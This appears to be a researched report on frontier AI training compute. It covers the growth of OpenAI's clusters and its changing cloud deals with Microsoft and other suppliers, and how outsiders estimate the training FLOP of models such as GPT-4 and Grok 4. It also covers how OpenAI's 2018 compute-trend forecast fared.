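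Peak speed rises by a factor of 400 from the first row to the last, in a little under six years. That is about 2.9x a year, or a doubling roughly every eight months. The last cluster has twenty times as many chips as the first, and each chip is twenty times as fast. If Fairwater has 500,000 GPUs, the factor is 1,000 and the doubling time is about seven months.

This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the first machine was finished and belonged to a single customer, while the last was a plan for a shared site. A safer comparison stops at GPT-4.5. From mid-2020 to mid-2024, peak speed grew between 32-fold and 79-fold, or 2.4x to 3x a year. The two calculations agree fairly well, but some of that agreement is luck, since there are only five rows and two of them are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

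### Thirteen billion dollars, partly in computing time

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI paid for the early growth. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. That month Microsoft committed a further $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) called this a "multibillion dollar investment" without naming the sum, and promised to spend more on specialised supercomputers for OpenAI. Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research and products.

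Discussions about the last investment began in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nadella called it a "one-way door" in his testimony in the Musk lawsuit, according to GeekWire. He said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so the decision meant taking scarce machines from its own AI teams.

Relying on one supplier soon limited OpenAI. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached six million daily users, the most its machines could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

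It is still unclear how much of the $13 billion was cash. Brockman called the 2019 money a "cash investment", according to SiliconANGLE (2019). *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports Altman saying that October that it was not merely credit to spend on Azure. But Altman also expected most of the money to go on computing, which OpenAI had agreed to buy from Microsoft, so much of the cash would return to Microsoft.

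Two later reports contradict, or at least complicate, the founders' account. The Information's *Free Rent* cites internal data showing that OpenAI had produced barely any revenue for Azure, because the 2019 deal "included a lot of Azure credits" that let it train models almost for free. If OpenAI had been paying for its machines with Microsoft's cash, Azure should have recorded the payments as sales. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, November 2023) reports from unnamed sources that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the newest $10 billion, and that a significant part of the total would come in instalments of cloud computing.

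These accounts fit together most naturally if the first billion was at least partly cash, with credits on top, and the later investments relied more on credits. Microsoft's filings do not show whether this is right. om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), a commentator's reading of a quarterly report, notes that Microsoft had funded $11.8 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of March 2026, but "funded" could cover cash or credits.

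Credit buys fewer machines at list prices than at a discount like the one in 2016, so the increase from $1 billion in 2019 to $10 billion in 2023 is a poor guide to how much OpenAI's hardware grew.

### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in three steps, beginning in January 2025. It first exchanged exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant that OpenAI could get capacity elsewhere only after Microsoft had the chance to supply it. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and announced that OpenAI had made a large new commitment to buy from Azure (Microsoft, 2025). The same day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. GeekWire pointed out that the new terms allowed OpenAI to work on Stargate with Oracle.

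The second step came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can raise money from ordinary shareholders. The change required Microsoft's consent. It left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent fundraising. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal.

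That agreement would also limit the compute used for Microsoft's models if the company used OpenAI's technology to develop its own artificial general intelligence before OpenAI had declared that such a system existed. Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds, but said they were much larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

Giving up the right of first refusal may have suited Microsoft too. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argues that OpenAI's infrastructure commitments, by then $1.4 trillion, far exceeded what Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. That fits Nadella's testimony that even in 2022 Microsoft had to make do with one supercomputer instead of two.

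The third step, in April 2026, allowed OpenAI to offer all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). Until then, developers who wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software could get them only through Azure. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer had complained in April that the old arrangement limited the company's reach among business customers.

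OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports put the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. Under the April agreement, these payments continue until 2030, up to a cap reported to be $38 billion. The agreement also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

Microsoft's stake has since shrunk, to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

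### OpenAI's other suppliers

Six days after the October 2025 agreement took effect, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI had left Amazon's cloud for Microsoft's in 2016. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief wrote that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now had several.

OpenAI had also hoped to own data centres. Its staff spent much of 2025 looking for sites across the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which summarises a report by The Information. It then found that lenders wanted much tougher terms from it than from a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle. So Oracle signs the leases and OpenAI uses the machines. At a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI settled for control of the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected, while SB Energy, a developer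 backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds and runs the site.

| Supplier | What OpenAI has contracted for |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure services on top of earlier commitments |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts at several US sites |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, later enlarged by $100 billion over eight |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs | up to $22.4 billion, by CoreWeave's own count in September 2025 |
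| Google | a cloud contract of unpublished size |
| SB Energy | about 1 gigawatt in Milam County, Texas |
| Cerebras, a maker of very large chips | 0.75 gigawatts through 2028, for inference |
| TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD's chips | 0.457 gigawatts for six years |

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, confirms that the Google contract existed before the April amendment. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, dates the newest deal, with TensorWave, to November 2026 and expects the first machines in the first half of 2027. Most of the capacity in the table is contracted, so the table shows where OpenAI is meant to get its computing power over the rest of the decade but gives little information about where it gets it now.

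Adding OpenAI's chip agreements to its announced data-centre capacity would count much of the same hardware twice, because the chips have to go into data centres. In 2025 the company announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of a chip of its own design that Broadcom would help to make. TensorWave's 457 megawatts come under the AMD agreement, and OpenAI has been getting its Nvidia chips through Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

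### Microsoft's share now

Neither company has published the share of OpenAI's machines that Microsoft supplies, but the contracts give a rough idea of its future share. The $250 billion promised to Microsoft is 18% of the $1.4 trillion in commitments that OpenAI had announced by October 2025. An analyst at the data company PitchBook, quoted by om.co, later put OpenAI's obligations at more than $1.15 trillion, which would make Microsoft's part at most 22%. That total probably includes the chip makers, although om.co says it covers only Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. With $250 billion for Microsoft and $138 billion for Amazon, om.co's account would leave over $760 billion for Oracle, whose contract the press has put at $300 billion. Microsoft's part of the new commitments is around a fifth, down from 100% in 2023. Its true share is somewhat higher, because the $250 billion comes on top of whatever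 OpenAI had already promised to buy from it.

OpenAI is paying Microsoft more than ever. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI since 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following three months, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter.

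These figures combine cloud bills with OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and Microsoft does not separate the two. OpenAI's sales were running at about $25 billion a year in the spring of 2026, so a 20% share would be around $5 billion. Subtracting that from the total for the year to June would leave roughly $19 billion for computing.

At $19 billion a year, OpenAI would need thirteen years to spend the $250 billion. Even if all of the latest quarter's $10 billion were for computing, it would need more than six years at that rate. Microsoft published no end date for the commitment, but unless it is far off, OpenAI's use of Azure will have to keep growing even as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's computing falls.

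## How outsiders estimate the compute of a training run

The size of a cluster limits what a laboratory can train on it, but to estimate a model's training compute, an outsider also needs to know how many of the chips were used and for how long. Without those facts, an outsider can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods need information from the developer, and the leading developers now disclose very little.

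### Counting the operations

For a transformer, the count reduces to a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, for 2 operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how the error would change with each layer's parameters, which is needed to adjust them, and how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue back to the previous layer. Epoch AI explains that each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations. Adjusting the parameters takes little arithmetic by comparison, because developers usually process a large batch of text before each adjustment.

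The formula leaves out part of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also counts the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers, although looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. These errors are usually small in large models.

GPT-3 is a simple case because OpenAI published what the formula needs. The model has 175 billion parameters, and AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs*, an online reference page, gives the training data as 300 billion tokens:

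6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

### Multiplying chips by hours

The other method is the one used for ImageGPT at the start:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Developers seldom publish the last factor, utilisation. Epoch AI's database of AI models has the most useful kind of utilisation figure for only 63 of its 3,731 entries, so outsiders usually have to assume one. Measured rates for large language models vary a good deal. Epoch AI cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google conversational model. At 25%, the 10,000-GPU machine that Microsoft unveiled in May 2020 could have trained GPT-3 in about 12 days, if OpenAI had used all of it and the chips were V100s.

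The peak speed can cause larger errors, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 19.5 × 10¹² with ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post. Using the wrong figure would change an estimate by a factor of 16. Epoch AI describes a fourfold uncertainty for the medical language model MedBERT, because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format.

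### How well the two methods agree

In its 2018 study, OpenAI used both methods wherever it could. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 that started the current boom in neural networks, needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through them 90 times:

1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 FLOP × 3 passes ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

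(The rounded inputs shown here give 0.0056.) The developers also reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. With a utilisation of 33%, that gives:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Four other models in the study allow the same comparison.

| Model | Purpose | Counting operations, petaflop/s-days | Chips and hours, petaflop/s-days |
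|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Recognising images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Recognising speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks automatically | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap between the two methods' estimates is a factor of 1.4, though their agreement depends partly on the utilisation assumed. OpenAI assumed 50% for DeepSpeech2. At its usual 33%, the chips-and-hours estimate would have been 0.16, about half the estimate from the other method. OpenAI claimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, which seems fair.

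Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, provides a more modern test. Meta published its size, 70 billion parameters, its 2 trillion training tokens and the 1,720,320 hours of A100 time that training took. Epoch AI works it out both ways:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The results differ by 9% and would match at a utilisation of 43.5%, which is well within the normal range. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the size of the model and its training data. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

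When a developer publishes the inputs to the calculation, an outsider can easily estimate a training run's compute to within a factor of two. For closed models, most of the error in estimates comes from those inputs.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no model size, hardware or training compute. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", as quoted in *GPT-4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect.

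Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the chips-and-hours method with second-hand reports for the inputs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. The usual figure for the hardware is the 25,000 A100s that SemiAnalysis reported. Over 95 days that makes:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × utilisation ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP × utilisation

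A utilisation of 33% reproduces Epoch AI's figure. Assuming 90 days of training at 30% utilisation gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 days at 50% gives 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The main doubt is whether the reports are right about the chips and the duration. If they are, the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how uncertain they are. The true value should have a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year, so a threefold error equals about eight months of growth and a 31-fold error more than two years. Epoch AI notes that Speculative estimates can rest on leaks, partial information about hardware, or a developer's statement that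 training took "months".

Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, which would put the model's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range looks too wide, because the bottom is below the compute of Llama 2-70B, a much weaker model, and the top is above the largest training run known more than three years later. In a separate list from mid-2025, Epoch AI labeled the estimate "low-precision", which it ranks above "speculative".

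Another clue comes from the start-up Inflection AI, which said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. If the newer model used at least as much as the older one, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection may have based its 40% figure on the same rumours as everyone else.

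### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and described its training in ratios. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) gives a second ratio: xAI had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

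Converting these ratios to FLOP requires an estimate of Grok 3's training compute, which Epoch AI had put at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. If both models used the same amount of compute for pre-training, counted as 1 unit, then reinforcement learning used another 1 unit for Grok 4 and 0.1 for Grok 3. The totals are 2 and 1.1 units, so Grok 4 used about 1.8 times as much compute as Grok 3, or about 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

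However, xAI may have been comparing chip time rather than operations. If the chips achieved only a quarter of their pretraining utilisation during reinforcement learning, the totals become 1.25 and 1.025, and the estimate for Grok 4 becomes 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's published figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ is closer to this second reading.

Chip time provides another check on the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days, at a cost of about $490 million. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 57%. That would be high for ordinary pre-training and very high for a run that was half reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation for half of the hours and 10% for the rest, the total would be only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI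 could have used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which would roughly double the peak speed. Otherwise, either the FLOP estimate is too high or the hours estimate is too low.

These alternatives range from 2.2 to 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about half to twice the published number. Epoch AI warns that the estimates depend on statements from xAI that "are often vague". It still graded Grok 3 as "high-precision" in its mid-2025 list, which was generous for a figure based largely on xAI's statements.

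### What the estimates leave out

An outsider who puts only the number of pre-training tokens into the formula leaves out the compute used for post-training. This omission used to matter little because post-training was short. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If that is right, the formula would give the same compute for all of these models.

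Outsiders could in principle count the compute used in reinforcement learning too, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, plus the compute used to learn from the results. But developers don't publish how many tokens their models generate in training. Hardware hours do include reinforcement learning, but converting them to FLOP is uncertain because it depends on the utilisation assumed. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. Ten million H100-hours come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and a twentieth of that at 1%.

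The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the parameters that are active for a given token. Developers often don't disclose how many are active, even when they announce the total. According to a comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, about 1 in 30 parameters are active in Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public parameters, so using the total would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

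Neither method normally includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Generating the text can take relatively little compute. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to produce a trillion tokens, 2% of what Llama 3.1 405B took to train. Training the model that writes the text takes far more, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that compute counts towards the new model.

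The same problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Developers rarely rule this out, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The imitated model can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's machines did the computing for those exchanges, so an estimate for MiniMax's models would not include it.

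By definition, training compute excludes failed runs and experiments, so even an exact figure would be a poor guide to what a model cost to develop.

### Estimating from test scores

If a developer has published neither the size of a model nor the hardware, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from test results, a procedure it calls imputation. For each test, it uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve showing how the score rises with compute. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates.

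To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and imputed it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with the true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵. It gave 4.6 times the true value for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

DeepSeek-V2's result illustrates the main weakness of imputation, which is that it estimates how much compute a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed to get the same scores. It therefore overestimates the compute of models trained with better methods and underestimates that of models that gained little from their compute. The latter may have happened with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for it, but Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chips and training time gives a higher range of about 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at utilisations of 30–50%.

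Imputing training compute from a model's scores does not work for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which do extra computing before they answer and so score better than their training compute would suggest. Researchers also cannot use imputed figures to study whether more compute leads to better scores, because the method assumes that it does.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from a developer's comments about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from a developer's past models is riskier. OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100x with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate would have given 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP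 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

### How much developers still disclose

In 2018, OpenAI confirmed most of its compute estimates with the people who had trained the models. For 2023, there was enough information to estimate the compute of 44 of the 70 notable base models (63%), according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Across Epoch AI's whole database, which goes back to 1950, the share is 38%.

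Disclosure is worse among the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. It graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no number, only a judgement that the model was probably above the threshold. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models were above or below it.

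Twelve of the 33 models date from 2025, and developers gave usable information for four of those. Meta gave the model size and amount of data for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and Huawei did the same for Pangu Ultra. xAI made statements about the hardware used for Grok 3, and Anthropic said roughly how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost to train. OpenAI and Google, which each had three models among the twelve, gave no information from which compute could be calculated directly.

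A wider survey shows the same decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The index had changed its criteria since the previous edition, which may explain part of the fall. But Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about the model.

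Published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, if any exist. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed it as the largest known training run. Anthropic has reportedly said that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is useful as a ceiling but doesn't identify the exceptions. Musk has announced that a new Grok base model has 1.5 trillion parameters, in a post reproduced by Backlist, but the formula also requires the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters.

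Some outsiders have tried to guess model sizes from the memory of the machines that serve them. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for each token. Even if those figures were right, the training compute would still be uncertain by a factor of five, from about 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 trillion training tokens to about 5 × 10²⁶ with 100 trillion.

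## OpenAI's 2018 measurement and the forecast it implied

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted fifteen estimates of training compute and drew a trend line that doubled every 3.4 months. The first version of the study gave 3.5 months, which is the figure that appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) and in early replies to the study.

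### Fifteen models on one line

Amodei and Hernandez chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate, so they were measuring the top of the field rather than typical projects. AlexNet, from 2012, is near the start of their trend line, and AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaZero are at the end. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, in October 2017. OpenAI estimated that training it took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,600 petaflop/s-days, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

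A 300,000-fold rise is a little over 18 doublings, and 61 months passed between the two programs, which gives the doubling time of 3.4 months. An error at the limit of OpenAI's stated accuracy would change this figure little. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high or too low, the doubling time would be 3.7 or 3.1 months, respectively.

The study divides the history into four eras. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast as before, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Using more GPUs brought little benefit at the time because spreading the training data over more chips had diminishing returns.

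In 2016 and 2017 new methods raised that limit, at least for some tasks. Researchers learned to process far more examples before each parameter update, so more chips could share the work. Architecture search trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design, and the candidates can be trained at the same time. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program uses a slow search to find good moves and then trains its network to pick them directly, and many machines can play the games at once. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

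OpenAI later extended the chart back to 1959 with about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Until 2012, compute doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. The older estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. They barely reflect the booms and busts in AI funding, although the data leave out expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules that attracted much of the early investment.

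### Why OpenAI thought the trend could continue

Chips had become better value, but OpenAI thought computing power had grown mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Two of the study's worked examples support this. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. It used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet and ran them for five times as long, but each chip was less than three times as fast.

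If the growth came from buying more chips, it could continue for as long as someone could buy more. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Most neural-network computing was inference, so companies could repurpose their much larger inference fleets for training, or afford to buy new ones. Start-ups were also promising more efficient chips. Cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency, but the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". With enough economic incentive, the trend could last "several more years".

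If computing power doubled every 3.4 months, the cost of a cluster would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in five years unless chips got cheaper.

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that past trends could not show how long it would last. Greg Brockman went further on 26 June 2018, when he told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years using only proven hardware technologies. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that once lasted a day and now lasted 800 years. In five more years it would last 100 million years, which is a further 125,000-fold increase. In his written *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he also expected the trend to continue, but gave a time frame of five years or more only for "substantial increases in compute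 each year".

### Who could pay for it

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute soon replied. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute for the largest experiments was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of the same amount of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

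Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including trial runs. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had spoken of hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects shared it. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

For the upper limit, Carey supposed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The trend would reach that amount in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The American government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and the trend would reach that in 5 to 6 years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another 3 to 4 years. Carey noted that it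 could end sooner if AI proved less useful than people hoped. He called Brockman's five years "a bold prediction", since by then no private company could keep up.

Carey mistakenly subtracted a yearly rate from a number of years. With this small error corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and reach the limits three to six months sooner.

He also thought that the trend could pass interesting milestones before it became too expensive to continue. On the median estimate he used, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. The estimates were very uncertain, ranging from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute is close to the median, but xAI released that model seven years after Carey wrote.

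Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the trend, even if real, could be a reason to expect slower progress, though many readers had taken it as a sign that very capable AI was near. Everyone could already see how much AI had improved. If that improvement had taken far more compute than people realised, then each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought and the growth was harder to sustain, so progress should slow soon and at a disappointing level. Garfinkel pointed out that people treat rising inputs as bad news in drug development, where spending climbs without better results. He also noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects, whose compute may matter less than the amount available to a typical good researcher.

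*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, accepted that algorithms must be weaker than people had assumed, but did not accept that advanced AI was therefore further off. It argued that nobody could measure AI's capabilities precisely, so people might have underestimated those instead. It also noted the lack of good data on whether projects since AlphaGo Zero had followed the trend.

### The forecast against GPT-4

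Brockman's five years ended in June 2023, so GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, is a fair test. It came 65 months after AlphaGo Zero:

65 months ÷ 3.4 ≈ 19.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 570,000

1.4 × 10²³ FLOP × 570,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the extrapolation is almost 4,000 times too high. It would still be more than 100 times too high if the true figure were 6.5 × 10²⁶, the top of the widest range that Epoch AI's grades would allow. GPT-4 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which means that compute doubled every nine months between the two. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have reached GPT-4's level in November 2019.

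At 33% utilisation, the 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 would have needed nearly a thousand years to complete a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At a dollar per chip-hour, the run would have cost over $200 billion, slightly more than Carey thought the American government could pay.

Growth soon fell behind the forecast. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added recent large models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Consistent with this, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the landmark model of 2012. That was only twice the multiple that AlphaGo Zero had reached in 2017.

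A commenter on Lyzhov's post recalled an earlier estimate that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put it roughly on the trend in early 2019. That figure came from counting 600 versions of the program as if each had trained for the full 14 days. Lyzhov thought that DeepMind had trained them largely one after another, and estimated 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Another commenter lowered this to 6 × 10²² because Lyzhov had confused chips with boards.

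### Why the extrapolation failed

Part of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a model on the trend line in spring 2021 would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling from AlphaGo Zero gives 7 × 10²⁶ for the same date. The two numbers probably differ because Lyzhov read his off OpenAI's fitted line, and AlphaGo Zero was about twenty times above it. Extending his number to March 2023 gives about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still 160 times too high for GPT-4. So, roughly, starting at AlphaGo Zero accounts for a factor of twenty in the error, and slower growth accounts for the rest.

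AlphaGo Zero also made the line steeper. Epoch AI excludes it and a related program, AlphaGo Master, from its own trend because they "single-handedly warp" it, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Most of their compute went on simulating games to produce training data, and it is unclear how much of that to count. An Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of OpenAI's figure, perhaps because the table's figure leaves out the simulated games. With that value, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be 5.8 months.

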